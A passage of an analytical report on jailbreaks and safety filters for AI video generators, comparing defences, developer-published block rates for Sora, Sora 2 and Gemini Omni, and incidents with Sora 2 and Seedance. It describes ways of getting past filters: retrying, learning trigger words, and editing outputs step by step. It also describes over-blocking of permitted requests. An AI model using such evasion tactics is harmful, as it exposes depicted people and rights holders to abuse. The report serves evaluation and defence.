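Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must measure the same thing, using the same kind of requests and the same rule for counting attempts, and the measurements must be accurate enough to support the comparison. Rates from different video studies rarely meet either condition. Testing one model before and after adding one defence, with everything else held constant, comes much closer to meeting both.

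### Defences before and after

Zou and colleagues' defence, TrajShield, works on the text prompt before the generator receives it. A language model separates the unchanging scene from the action and predicts how the action would develop at the beginning, middle and end of the clip. At each point it scores the risk from the current action, from any escalation since the previous point, and from where the scene is heading. If the highest score crosses a threshold, the system rewrites the action from that point on and leaves the setting and earlier events unchanged. In their example, two men argue heatedly in a parking lot. The prompt mentions no violence, but a generator might continue the scene into a fight, so TrajShield would rewrite the action to keep the argument verbal.

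Sun and colleagues built VPA-Guard for requests that include pictures. It looks up similar cases in a collection of 42 known attacks and gives them to the video model with the user's request, explaining why each case is harmful. The table gives attack success rates with and without each defence.

| Defence | Generator | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajShield | Sora 2 | 90.7% | 20.9% |
| | Veo 3.1 | 70.3% | 16.0% |
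| | PixVerse 5.5 | 70.0% | 15.6% |
| | Seedance 1.5 Pro | 69.9% | 18.3% |
| | Hailuo 2.3 | 68.9% | 18.1% |
| | Kling 2.1 | 51.4% | 17.6% |
| VPA-Guard | Wan 2.7 | 100.0% | 50.2% |
| | Kling 2.6 | 99.6% | 61.2% |
| | Hailuo | 81.2% | 44.9% |
| | Veo 3.1 | 74.8% | 42.2% |

The headline reductions are also in different units. Zou and colleagues' "52.44%" is a fall in percentage points, or about three-quarters of the original rate. Sun and colleagues' 44.2% is a proportion of the original rate, and their average fall in percentage points is about 39. Neither figure shows which defence is better, because the two were tested against different attacks.

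TrajShield's gains depend on the language model that does the rewriting. With five different language models, the attack success rate for gore on Kling ranged from 16% to 42%. When Zou and colleagues removed the final rewriting step, Kling's attack success rate for harmful sequences of actions rose to 64%, compared with 28% with no defence. Perhaps the earlier steps spelled out the harmful story more clearly than the user had.

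To check whether the defence made videos for permitted requests less accurate, Zou and colleagues tested it on 300 descriptions of everyday activities. The videos matched the text about as well as they did without the defence. On Sora 2, the similarity score rose from 0.715 to 0.716, and the largest drop among the three generators tested was from 0.717 to 0.701, on Veo. But everyday activities are easy cases. The users most likely to notice this defence are film-makers writing tense scenes that the rules allow, and Zou and colleagues don't report how often it would rewrite those.

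Sun and colleagues chose harder permitted requests, which used the same kinds of visual instructions as the attacks but had no harmful purpose. With VPA-Guard, each of the four generators refused between four and seven of the 45 requests (8.9% to 15.6%). These estimates are rough because the sample is small. Two of the generators refused six requests, which is compatible with a true refusal rate from about 5% to 27%.

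The defence by Pang and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, stops generation partway through. A diffusion model makes a video by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, 50 in this case. The researchers trained detectors to examine a rough estimate of the video at each step and vote on whether the finished video would be unsafe. They tested the system on three open generators, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless videos.

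With detectors checking the first 20 steps, the system caught 99% of the harmful videos from the generator MagicTime and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. For VideoCrafter, it caught 94% and wrongly flagged 13%. A 13% false-positive rate would be a serious problem on a real service, where most requests are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 videos were harmful, the system would catch 94 of them and stop 1,287 harmless ones, nearly 14 for every harmful video it caught.

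Pang and colleagues also report a tenfold saving in computing time, since generation can stop after five of the 50 steps. At five steps, however, the most accurate setting missed 13% of MagicTime's harmful videos and 25% of VideoCrafter's. Checking 20 steps is more accurate but saves only about 60% of the computation on a blocked video. A company might use the early check to stop obvious cases with little computation and keep an ordinary output filter for the rest.

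### Attackers who know about the defence

Most of these tests replay attacks designed for an older system. A real attacker would study the new defence and change tactics. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning (2026)*, a paper on image models, gives the standard argument for testing against such an attacker: the defender can't assume that nobody will gain access to the defence.

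Zou and colleagues tested TrajShield against four existing attacks as well as plain requests, and it kept success rates between roughly 6% and 21%. This is good evidence that the defence doesn't depend on recognising one kind of wording. But none of the four attacks was designed to mislead TrajShield's prediction of how a scene would develop. Pang and colleagues used requests that an existing method had optimised to get past the filters of image generators. Their system caught at least 91% of the resulting harmful videos when it checked 20 steps, but the attacker had never tried to fool its detectors.

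VPA-Guard had a further advantage because Sun and colleagues chose its 42 examples to cover every attack format and type of harm in the benchmark they then used to test it. It did worst on one of the six formats, for which the attack success rate on Veo rose from 67.6% to 73.5% with the defence on. After a failure, the system can add the attack to its examples, which should help against repeats, but somebody first has to notice that the video was harmful.

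Researchers have also tried to make video models forget how to produce certain content, an approach called unlearning. *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* (2025) describes a test of this defence against an attack designed for unlearned models. On 100 requests for pornography that the defence had blocked completely, the attack raised the share of unsafe frames from 0% to 4%. The test therefore excluded the defence's known failures. The 4% could mean that a few videos were entirely unsafe or that many had a brief unsafe moment. In *FADE* (2026), a newer unlearning method had the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared under four existing attacks, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't evaluate attacks aimed at its components.

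*AEGIS* (2026) tested a defence for still images against an attacker who had access to the model's internals and optimised requests specifically to avoid triggering the defence. The attack's success rate stayed near zero. This is much stronger evidence than blocking an old attack, but it covers only the kinds of optimisation the researchers tried, and a defence for single images may not work on video.

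Users of a hosted service can't normally see inside the model as that attacker could, but they can see what gets refused and try again. If each attempt had an 18% chance of success, roughly the average across generators with TrajShield, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts would be 63%. Researchers could test this by letting attackers without inside knowledge see each refusal and retry a fixed number of times, then reporting the success rate after each retry.

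## What developers measure before release

A developer can test its safeguards in ways that outsiders can't. It can switch off the filters to see what the model produces without them, and it can send thousands of prohibited requests without being banned. OpenAI published some of its results for both Sora models. Google described its tests when it launched Gemini Omni but gave no safety rates.

### Testing the first Sora

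Red teamers in nine countries tested the first Sora between September and December 2024 and made more than 15,000 generations, according to OpenAI's system card. OpenAI kept changing the safeguards during the testing. For instance, it added protections after the testers found that setting a scene in certain places or situations weakened the filters for sexual content. Nobody could calculate a meaningful failure rate from these generations, because the product was changing and the testers were looking for its weak points.

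OpenAI based its published rates on test prompts from three sources. Some came from an early-access programme for artists, in which more than 300 users made over 500,000 requests. Red teamers supplied others, and GPT-4 wrote more where real examples were scarce, such as for videos that are more sexually suggestive than the user intended.

OpenAI's input filter stopped 97.25% of the violating samples of nudity and suggestive content, and the input and output filters together stopped 97.59%. OpenAI used only about 200 samples, so roughly five got through, and the true block rate could be from about 94% to 99%.

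The two percentages differ by about one sample. The output filter stopped about one in eight of the samples that reached it. If it had stopped 97% of them, fewer than one in 1,000 of all samples tested would have got past both layers. These numbers are tiny, and the few samples that pass an input filter may be borderline cases that are hard for any filter to classify. Still, if two layers tend to miss the same things, they add much less protection than their separate block rates suggest.

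OpenAI tested its filter for deceptive election content on about 500 synthetic prompts. The filter caught 98.23% of the violations (recall), and 88.80% of the prompts it flagged were violations (precision). The filter was a customised version of GPT, and GPT-4 apparently generated the test prompts. Models from the same family may generate and recognise similar kinds of deceptive requests, while someone who wants to mislead voters may write something quite different.

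The most detailed results are for a classifier that predicts whether a picture shows someone under 18. OpenAI ran it on 4,974 images. It correctly identified 1,555 of 1,589 images of realistic children, or 97.86%. Most of its false alarms were on cartoons and other fictitious children, which the rules allowed in non-sexual scenes, and it flagged 323 of those 1,050 images, or 31%. OpenAI said it had chosen to be cautious about minors.

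OpenAI seems to have swapped two of the percentages it published. It gives the accuracy for realistic adults as 99.28%, but by its own counts the classifier wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370, an accuracy of 97.37%. The card lists that figure for fictitious adults. OpenAI also warned that such models can underestimate the age of people from some racial groups, but it published no results by group.

### Sora 2's rates by category

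For Sora 2, red teamers collected thousands of prompts designed to produce prohibited content. OpenAI ran these through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which tries to fulfil every request. OpenAI then graded the videos and turned them into an automated test. The test measured how much violating content the product's filters blocked and how much harmless content they let through.

| Category | Violating content blocked | Harmless content let through |
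|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, without a likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

The filters missed 4.9% of violent videos and only 0.3% of those about self-harm, a 16-fold difference that is easy to overlook because the block rates look similar. Self-harm also had the most over-blocking, at 5.4%. A stricter threshold for self-harm would produce both results, since a filter that blocks on weaker evidence catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable videos. Strictness can't explain the whole table, though, because the filters did better on both measures when sexual content involved a real person's likeness than when it didn't.

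It's hard to tell whether the filters would do better or worse in everyday use than in the test. The test was harder than normal use in some ways. Its prompts came from people trying to break the system, and OpenAI scored the filters on finished videos, which seems to leave out requests the input filter would have stopped first. But OpenAI also used what it learned from red teaming to adjust its blocklists and thresholds. If it adjusted them on the same prompts it later used for the test, the rates would overstate how well the filters work. OpenAI doesn't mention keeping a separate set of prompts for the final measurement.

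It also doesn't give the number of videos in each category. If a category had 300 violating videos, a measured block rate of 96% would be consistent with a true rate of about 93% to 98%, and several of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

The card's biggest limitation is that it gives no rate for copyright infringement, content involving minors, or misuse of a likeness outside sexual content. It also has no test of the identity check that Reality Defender fooled within a day. NewsGuard's fake news bulletins don't clearly belong in any of the six categories. Much of what went wrong in Sora 2's first weeks would therefore not have changed these figures, even if OpenAI had measured all six categories perfectly.

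OpenAI has since used a different format for still images. *ChatGPT Images 2.5* sorts all the prompts meant to produce prohibited images into three groups by outcome. The last column here is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Safe image | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, shown | Share of unsafe results shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 6.8% |
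| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 6.6% |

Sunburst's failure rate is 1.09% of all prompts, or 4.7% of unsafe results. Sora 2's rates are percentages of unsafe results. Most of the nearly fourfold difference between Sunburst's 1.09% and the 4% of sexual videos that Sora 2's filters missed therefore comes from the choice of denominator rather than from better filters.

The new format also reports results for the model and its filters separately. Flare showed fewer unsafe images than the older ChatGPT Images 2.0 because its model more often produced safe images in response to bad requests. Its filters let through a slightly larger share of the unsafe images that the model did produce.

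### What Google publishes about Omni

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini Omni Flash, dated 19 May 2026, describes evaluations during and after training, red teaming by specialists outside the development team, larger-scale automated red teaming, and a review before release. The company looked for both deliberate misuse and harmful results from innocent requests. OpenAI's Sora 2 rates cover only adversarial prompts, so they leave out harmful results from innocent requests.

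But the May card doesn't include a block rate, an over-blocking rate or the number of test prompts. Google promised to publish results when it opened the model to developers, but only for capabilities such as editing and turning text into video.

Google does publish safety results for other models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, a language model card updated the same day, includes results from some of its automated safety evaluations, so a company-wide rule against publishing such numbers can't explain the lack of results for the video model. Video tests may be less settled and harder to grade, or Google may not have liked the results.

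Google has kept issuing cards for new versions. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists an update to the Omni Flash card on 27 August and a card for Omni 1.2 Flash dated 5 November, the days Google announced versions 1.1 and 1.2. The August card also covers version 1.1, according to the developer guide Agentpedia. In late November, Google DeepMind's product page for Omni still listed the same kinds of testing as the May card, without any rates.

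ByteDance had an outside red team test Seedance 2.0, but neither ByteDance, for Seedance, nor xAI, for Grok Imagine, appears to have published rates like OpenAI's.

Missing rates aren't evidence of weak filters, and Google may well have tested Omni more thoroughly than OpenAI tested Sora. But outsiders can compare OpenAI's 96% with their own results and argue that it's wrong. They can't do this with a statement that specialists carried out red teaming, which is true however often the specialists got past the filters.

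### A million requests

The effect of a 96% block rate depends on how many people use the service and what they ask for. If a service receives one million requests, 1% of them prohibited, and its filters block 96% of the prohibited requests and 4% of the permitted ones, then 400 prohibited requests get through and 39,600 permitted ones are blocked. The two filter rates are close to OpenAI's for sexual content that doesn't use a person's likeness, but the 1% is made up.

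| | Requests | Refused | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 10,000 | 9,600 | 400 |
| Permitted | 990,000 | 39,600 | 950,400 |

The service lets 400 prohibited requests through and refuses 39,600 permitted ones. Only 9,600 of its 49,200 refusals, about one in five, are correct, because permitted requests outnumber prohibited ones 99 to 1.

The 4% over-blocking rate is probably too high for ordinary traffic. OpenAI seems to have taken its harmless examples from the same adversarial prompts as the harmful ones, which would make them much closer to breaking the rules than a typical request. If the rate were 0.4%, the service would wrongly refuse 3,960 requests, and 71% of its refusals would be correct.

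The same arithmetic applies to the first Sora's election filter. OpenAI doesn't say what share of the prompts behind the 88.80% precision were violations. If half were, the filter must have wrongly flagged about 12% of the rest. With the same error rates, its precision would fall to about 7% on traffic with 1% violations.

A developer also can't just tighten the filter after an embarrassing jailbreak, because a stricter filter refuses more permitted requests. Suppose that, with the same traffic, a stricter threshold raises the block rate from 96% to 98% and over-blocking from 4% to 6%. The service would stop another 200 prohibited requests but refuse another 19,800 permitted ones, or 99 for every additional prohibited request stopped. That may be worthwhile to block sexual images of children, but few people would accept it to block cartoon violence.

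### Seventeen attempts

In the second example, one user makes 17 attempts to generate a prohibited video. If each attempt has a 96% chance of being blocked, regardless of the results of the others, the chance that all 17 fail is 0.96^17, or about 0.50. The user therefore has about an even chance of getting at least one prohibited video.

By the same calculation, Sora 2's published block rates imply that an attacker would need about 14 attempts for an even chance of success with violence and 231 with self-harm. These figures somewhat understate the attempts needed, because OpenAI measured the share of violating videos that its filters blocked, and an attempt can also fail when the model makes something harmless. Sunburst's 1.09% rate accounts for those failures and implies about 63 attempts for an even chance.

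Real attempts aren't independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low, depending on what the user does. If someone resubmits the same text, the input filter will often make the same decision. Resubmitting helps more against the output filter, because the model generates a different video each time.

A user who learns from refusals can do much better than the simple calculation suggests. OpenAI reports that red teamers testing the first Sora noticed over many attempts which words triggered the safeguards and adjusted their requests. If the chance of success starts at 4% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, the user has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in 17 attempts.

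Account enforcement lowers the chance that a user succeeds at least once. If the service suspends the user after five blocked requests, that chance falls to about 18% under the original assumptions, until the user opens another account.

A model can therefore have a high block rate and still be jailbroken on its first day. In the first example, 400 prohibited requests get through, and someone needs only one of them to announce a jailbreak. OpenAI warned in the Sora 2 card that some violations might still get past its safeguards.

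A public jailbreak that worked repeatedly would be harder to reconcile with the published rate. At a 96% block rate, ten successes in 20 attempts would almost never happen by chance. A tester who got that result would probably have found a kind of prompt that OpenAI's test set lacked.

### What the tests miss

Laboratory results suggest that the gap between a developer's figures and outside tests can be very large. OpenAI reported blocking at least 95% of violating content in each of the six categories in its table, but when Zou and colleagues sent Sora 2 plainly worded requests from T2VSafetyBench, 90.7% succeeded. Some disagreement is unsurprising because the benchmark includes copyright and public figures, which OpenAI's table leaves out.

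The choice of categories can't explain all of it, though. Suppose Sora 2 had let through 4% of the benchmark's requests for pornography and gore and every request in the other 12 categories. If all 14 categories counted equally, its average failure rate would have been only 86%.

Something else must also have differed. The researchers' judge may have counted videos that OpenAI's rules allow, such as an ordinary fight scene, or OpenAI may have used weaker filters in the service the researchers tested. Outsiders can't tell which without OpenAI's prompts and grading rules.

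What developers learn before release also depends on who writes the prompts. The early-access users of the first Sora were mainly artists and film-makers, who made about 1,700 requests each. Testing with such users is a good way to learn how professionals use the tool and where the filters get in their way. OpenAI learned from them that a storytelling tool needs more flexibility than ChatGPT on some sensitive subjects. But a few hundred invited artists are unlikely to think of everything that a million members of the public will try in a week.

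Most published rates also come from single prompts, whereas users can work in steps. Red teamers testing the first Sora sometimes took their most worrying result so far and edited it with Sora's tools until they had prohibited content that no single prompt could produce. They also found gaps in the filters for uploads, which OpenAI worked to close before release. OpenAI's published rates for nudity and election content don't show how often this step-by-step editing worked before or after those changes.

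Features added after launch create the same problem. The Sora 2 card describes a product that didn't accept video uploads and restricted photographs of people. OpenAI later described extra protections for characters (its new name for cameos), including an optional stricter setting against embarrassing scenes, but gave no figures for them. In March 2026, OpenAI's web version of the card still had the table from September 2025, with no results for anything the company had added since.

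Google's Omni changed considerably within six months. According to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, version 1.1 lets users extend a video in ten-second steps to a total of 40 seconds, fix its first and last frames, and supply short clips as references. Extending a scene or fixing its first and last frames gives users new ways to make videos that are harmful only when seen as a sequence. Google may have tested these features, but the announcement includes no safety results.

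Some changes affect safety without adding any new kind of content. Version 1.1 can make low-resolution drafts at a third of the usual cost. This helps film-makers, but if the filters treat drafts like other videos, it also lets a persistent user make three attempts for the price of one. Nangia (2026) announced for Google, in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, that version 1.2 costs a further 30% less and makes 15-second clips, up from ten seconds. At 24 frames a second, the output filter therefore has up to 360 frames to check instead of 240. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that the new version also produces more natural speech, which makes it more important for the filters to check how a voice sounds as well as the words.

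A developer could address much of this by running the same test prompts through each new feature and publishing dated results. Readers could then see whether a new feature had weakened an old safeguard. To account for persistent users, the developer could also report how often jailbreaks succeed after several retries.

### Why the test prompts stay private

OpenAI doesn't explain in either Sora card why it keeps its test prompts private, but there are good reasons to. A full list would include the prompts that worked, so publishing it would carry the same risks as publishing a jailbreak. The blocked prompts would also help attackers, because a list with results would show them what triggers a refusal, which the first Sora's red teamers needed many attempts to learn.

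Publishing the test prompts would also make the test unreliable, because the prompts can end up in the training data for new filters, which then score well on them without getting better at anything else. A developer that wants to compare this year's filter with last year's needs prompts that neither was trained on. And some test material, such as child abuse images, is illegal to share.

These are strong reasons to withhold prompts and exact thresholds, but much weaker reasons to withhold rates. OpenAI's under-18 table shows how many images of each kind the company used and how many the classifier got wrong, which would be little help to someone trying to fool the classifier. A developer could also safely publish the number of prompts in each category, where they came from, which version of the service it tested and whether it had tuned the filters on the same prompts.

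Publishing a low block rate could help attackers decide where to concentrate. If Google announced that Omni blocked 99% of sexual content but only 80% of fake news footage, people who wanted fake news footage would know it was worth persisting. They can also learn this in an afternoon by trying, as NewsGuard's two analysts did with Sora 2, but the people who might appear in the footage have no such easy way to find out how well the service protects them.

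The developer could give the prompts to an outside auditor, who would run them on the public service and publish only the totals. The auditor could also add prompts that the developer hadn't seen. A much lower block rate on these would suggest that the developer had tuned its filters to its own test.

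## What changed after disclosure: Sora 2 and Seedance

OpenAI and ByteDance each tightened their filters after the launch of a video model, Sora 2 and Seedance respectively, caused an uproar. Comparing each model before and after gives some idea of which repairs work, but each company changed several things at once, so the effect of any one change is hard to isolate. Many of the clips behind the uproar also came from ordinary requests that didn't try to bypass a filter. The companies responded to those by adding a filter or changing a rule, which is poor evidence of how well they could repair a filter that somebody had bypassed.

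### Sora 2's first weeks

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | OpenAI launches Sora 2, and users fill the app with copyrighted characters |
| 8 October | Users complain that Sora now refuses too much |
| 16 October | OpenAI pauses videos of Martin Luther King Jr. |
| 23 March 2026 | OpenAI publishes rules for animating photographs of real people |
| Late March | OpenAI announces that Sora will close |
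| 26 April | Sora closes |

A 404 Media reporter opened the Sora app and within moments saw videos of Pikachu stealing from a pharmacy and SpongeBob giving a speech as Hitler. Another user made a video of SpongeBob carrying out the 9/11 attacks. Most of the violent videos in these early reports were grotesque jokes featuring well-known cartoon characters.

Sora 2 launched with an opt-out policy, according to *Five Studios, Two Senators, One Target* (2026) by Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to video models. Users could generate a character unless its owner objected. By the strict definition, a request for Pikachu wasn't a jailbreak, because OpenAI's safeguards weren't yet meant to stop it. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the big Hollywood studios, complained that infringing videos had "proliferated on OpenAI's service", and within weeks OpenAI moved towards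 giving rights holders more control.

Eight days after the launch, users were complaining that the guardrails were now too strict and that they struggled to generate anything without a violation notice, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*. Sora blocked requests for Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh. When the reporter asked for Dracula hanging out in Paris, the app showed a warning about "similarity to third-party content".

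Those three characters are in the public domain, at least in their original forms. Steamboat Willie is the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse. Its American copyright expired at the start of 2024, but later versions of Mickey are still protected, so a filter that judges resemblance has to distinguish the 1928 version from the later ones. Dracula comes from an 1897 novel and anyone may use him, but film studios own some of the best-known pictures of him. OpenAI's warning mentioned similarity, which suggests that the filter measured resemblance and could not check who owned the rights.

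It's hard to know how far OpenAI overcorrected, because people whose requests go through don't complain and OpenAI's system card has no over-blocking rate for copyright. But a filter that refuses Dracula is blocking requests very different from the ones that caused the trouble. This probably happened because OpenAI made the repair in about a week, and lowering a filter's threshold is faster than teaching it to tell the public-domain Mickey Mouse from the copyrighted one.

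The next repair came on 16 October, when OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. announced that Sora would stop making videos of King while the company strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. Users had been making disrespectful videos of him. Sora's block on public figures didn't cover historical figures, so these videos probably didn't require a jailbreak either. OpenAI also offered to let representatives of other historical figures opt out, but this doesn't help figures whose families never hear about the videos.

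### Photographs of friends and family

OpenAI also loosened Sora 2's launch restriction on the use of photographs of people. The rules it published on 23 March 2026 let users upload and animate a picture of family or friends after attesting that everyone in it had consented.

An attestation is easier to fake than the camera check, which Reality Defender had fooled within a day of the launch, because a dishonest user only has to lie. OpenAI compensated by applying stricter content rules to these videos than to those made with characters (its later name for cameos), and even stricter rules if the picture included a child or a young-looking person. Each of these videos also carried a watermark when the user shared it.

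This is a reasonable way to handle consent that a company can't verify, because it at least limits what users can do if they lie. But the people in the photographs had fewer ways to find out about videos of themselves. Someone with a character could see every video that used it, including other people's unshared drafts, and could delete them. OpenAI described nothing similar for a person who appeared only in someone else's photograph, and who might not have had a Sora account.

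OpenAI doesn't give any test results for the new rules, and they applied for only about a month before the product closed.

### Why Sora closed

OpenAI gave no reason in its notice of the closure. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that the closure came after downloads had fallen 45% by January and a licensing deal with Disney had collapsed. Those are commercial explanations, and there is no good evidence that jailbreaks led to the decision.

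The October refusals may have contributed to the fall in downloads, since the app was presumably less fun without characters like Pikachu, its main attraction. But downloads of a viral app usually fall once the novelty wears off, and Sora's early pace of a million installs in five days would have been hard to sustain. Downloads also count only new users, so they don't show whether existing ones left. Only OpenAI could check whether people who met more refusals stopped using the app sooner.

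### Seedance 2.0 and the rooftop fight

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 February | ByteDance officially launches Seedance 2.0 in China |
| 13 February | Disney sends the first cease-and-desist letter |
| By 16 February | ByteDance promises stronger safeguards |
| 20 February | The MPA sends its own letter |
| Mid-March | ByteDance suspends the global rollout |
| Late March | CapCut introduces the model in seven countries, with new safeguards |
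| 7 April | CapCut extends it to the United States |
| 31 July | ByteDance launches Seedance 2.5 |
| August | A test finds version 2.5 blocking Hollywood material |
| 17 August | ByteDance and the MPA announce an agreement |
| 16 November | ByteDance opens the 4K version of Seedance 2.5 to developers |

The clip that made Seedance 2.0 notorious shows Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. The Irish director Ruairí Robinson posted it on X on 11 February and said it came from "a 2 line prompt", TechSpot (2026) reported. He may also have attached reference pictures, which the model accepts, but there's no sign that he disguised the request or tried repeatedly to get past a filter.

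Other users quickly made clips of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob. Senator Blackburn's office (2026) and Senator Peter Welch wrote to ByteDance that someone had also rewritten the ending of *Stranger Things* within 24 hours. On the day of the official launch, the MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, accused ByteDance of running a service "without meaningful safeguards against infringement", according to Screen Daily. The studios have an obvious interest in making that accusation, but Robinson's two-line prompt supports it.

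Disney's letter came the next day and Paramount's over the weekend. Disney complained that ByteDance treated its characters like "free public domain clip art", according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). Netflix, Sony and Warner Bros. followed. Atlas Cloud counts five studios and The Next Web counts six. The MPA's letter on 20 February was its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

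The letters objected to both the model's output and its training, and a filter can address only the output. According to ArcaMax, Warner Bros. argued that ByteDance had trained the model on the studio's films, which it called "a deliberate design choice". Blocking Darth Vader at the output stage prevents new clips of him, but it doesn't remove the model's ability to generate him. If ByteDance removes the block, or somebody finds a service without one, people can make those clips again.

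Within days, ByteDance promised to "strengthen current safeguards". The MPA replied in its letter that it needed "far more than general statements", and the two senators called the promise a "delay tactic", according to *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office. ByteDance had planned to release the model worldwide in mid-March through its cloud service and a standalone app, but reportedly shelved the launch (The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*). The Chinese services stayed online throughout, according to Atlas Cloud.

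### The March rollout

ByteDance brought Seedance 2.0 to CapCut about six weeks after the Chinese launch, starting with paying customers in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes tests by ByteDance's safety and intellectual property teams with an unnamed outside red team. CapCut refused to make videos from pictures or footage containing real faces. It also added an invisible watermark, meant to identify a clip even after someone altered it, and technology to block copyrighted characters.

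CapCut expanded the rollout beyond the limited list of countries on 25 March and again on 28 March, when it added parts of Europe. The rollout reached Japan on 31 March and the United States on 7 April. A staged release lets a company find problems while fewer people are using the product, but a couple of weeks isn't much time to find them, fix them and test the fixes.

The Next Web called the block on uploaded faces, the safeguard that drew the most attention, a direct response to the deepfake controversy. But the block would not have stopped the most famous deepfake if Robinson typed two lines and uploaded nothing. Refusing that request requires a text filter that recognises the actors' names or an output filter that recognises their faces. CapCut says it also blocks prompts that break its rules and reviews the finished video before the user sees it, so one of those checks may have caught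 the request.

By April the MPA sounded friendlier toward ByteDance. According to Atlas Cloud, Rivkin told cinema owners at the CinemaCon trade show that ByteDance "took our feedback".

### Seedance 2.5 and the August test

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. It makes clips of up to 30 seconds, twice the previous limit. CapCut offered it to subscribers over 16 in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America. The announcement didn't include the United States, although CapCut released a new image model there on the same day.

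In August, the Hollywood trade publication Deadline reported research on whether the new safeguards worked. According to WorldPing's short summary of that report, *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, the research found that Seedance 2.5 was "successfully blocking" attempts to copy Hollywood's intellectual property. The headline of a Russian summary, PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*, refers specifically to blocking deepfakes of Cruise and Pitt.

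This is the closest either case comes to a retest, and it suggests a real improvement. Six months earlier, a two-line prompt was enough to produce a convincing video of Tom Cruise. But WorldPing's summary doesn't name the researchers or give the requests, the number of attempts or a success rate, and the strength of the result depends heavily on these details. If the researchers made 20 requests and Seedance refused them all, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. If it refused all of 200 requests, the rate would be unlikely to exceed 1.5%.

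It also matters whether the researchers repeated February's plain requests or tried to get around the filter. Refusing a plain request for Spider-Man shows that a filter now exists, but withstanding sustained attempts to get past it would show much more. Nothing in the summary suggests that the researchers tried requests the rules allow, such as one for Dracula. A generator that refused Dracula as well as Darth Vader would pass a test made up only of prohibited requests, and Sora's experience in October makes refusal of permitted requests a realistic worry.

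Even with full details, it would be difficult to tell which change caused the improvement. The uproar in February concerned version 2.0 in ByteDance's Chinese services. By August, the version, the market and the filters had all changed. CapCut had been blocking characters since March, so version 2.0 might have passed the same test in April. Running one list of requests on both versions in the same service would have shown whether the new version caused the improvement.

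The studios' behaviour is some evidence too. On 17 August, ByteDance and the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding on protecting films and television from AI copying. Rivkin, who had complained in February that there were no meaningful safeguards, now praised ByteDance for working with the MPA on "meaningful guardrails". The studios know their characters and employ people to look for copies, so they would probably have noticed if Seedance 2.5 were still producing them freely. But the MPA had just signed the agreement, so it had a reason to speak well of it.

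Knapp's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (2026) notes that the MPA and ByteDance didn't readily share specific details. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) reports that Rivkin also spoke of working to "further fortify" the safeguards, so the MPA evidently doesn't consider the work finished.

CapCut may have removed or relaxed its block on real faces by then, as OpenAI did with photographs in Sora. CapCut had described the block as a restriction for "this initial rollout", and its *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026) doesn't mention it, though it may still be in place. The company still prohibits unauthorised use of a likeness, and says it enforces the rule with prompt blocking, moderation and user reports.

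If the block is still in place, it has to check more files per request. Seedance 2.0 accepted up to nine reference images at a time, while 2.5 accepts up to 30, along with ten video clips and ten audio clips, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). If a face detector missed one photograph in 100, and its errors were independent, it would miss at least one face in about 9% of requests containing nine photographs of people and 26% of those containing 30. One missed photograph could be enough for the model to copy the person in it.

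### Whether blocks on names and faces hold better

Blocking a particular character or person should be easier than judging harm in general. The developer knows what to look for and can compare the finished frames with reference pictures, which the owner has good reason to supply. The story also doesn't affect whether there is a match, since Darth Vader is the same character at a funeral or in a car advertisement.

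Sora 2 fits this idea fairly well. In October 2025, when it was also refusing to generate Dracula, Sora made videos for 16 of the 20 false news claims that NewsGuard tried. A filter can be trained to recognize SpongeBob, but it can't determine from the image whether a Moldovan official really destroyed any ballots.

There are other explanations for the difference. OpenAI had more reason to hurry over the characters because studios send legal letters about them, whereas nobody owns the facts about a Moldovan election. It's also debatable whether OpenAI's rules prohibited NewsGuard's videos. And filters for some broad categories of harm do well in developers' own tests. OpenAI reported that Sora 2's filters blocked 99.7% of self-harm content, a category that no list of names could define. A more useful distinction may be whether a filter can detect the violation from the video alone. That is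 often possible with self-harm or a famous face, but not with a false news report.

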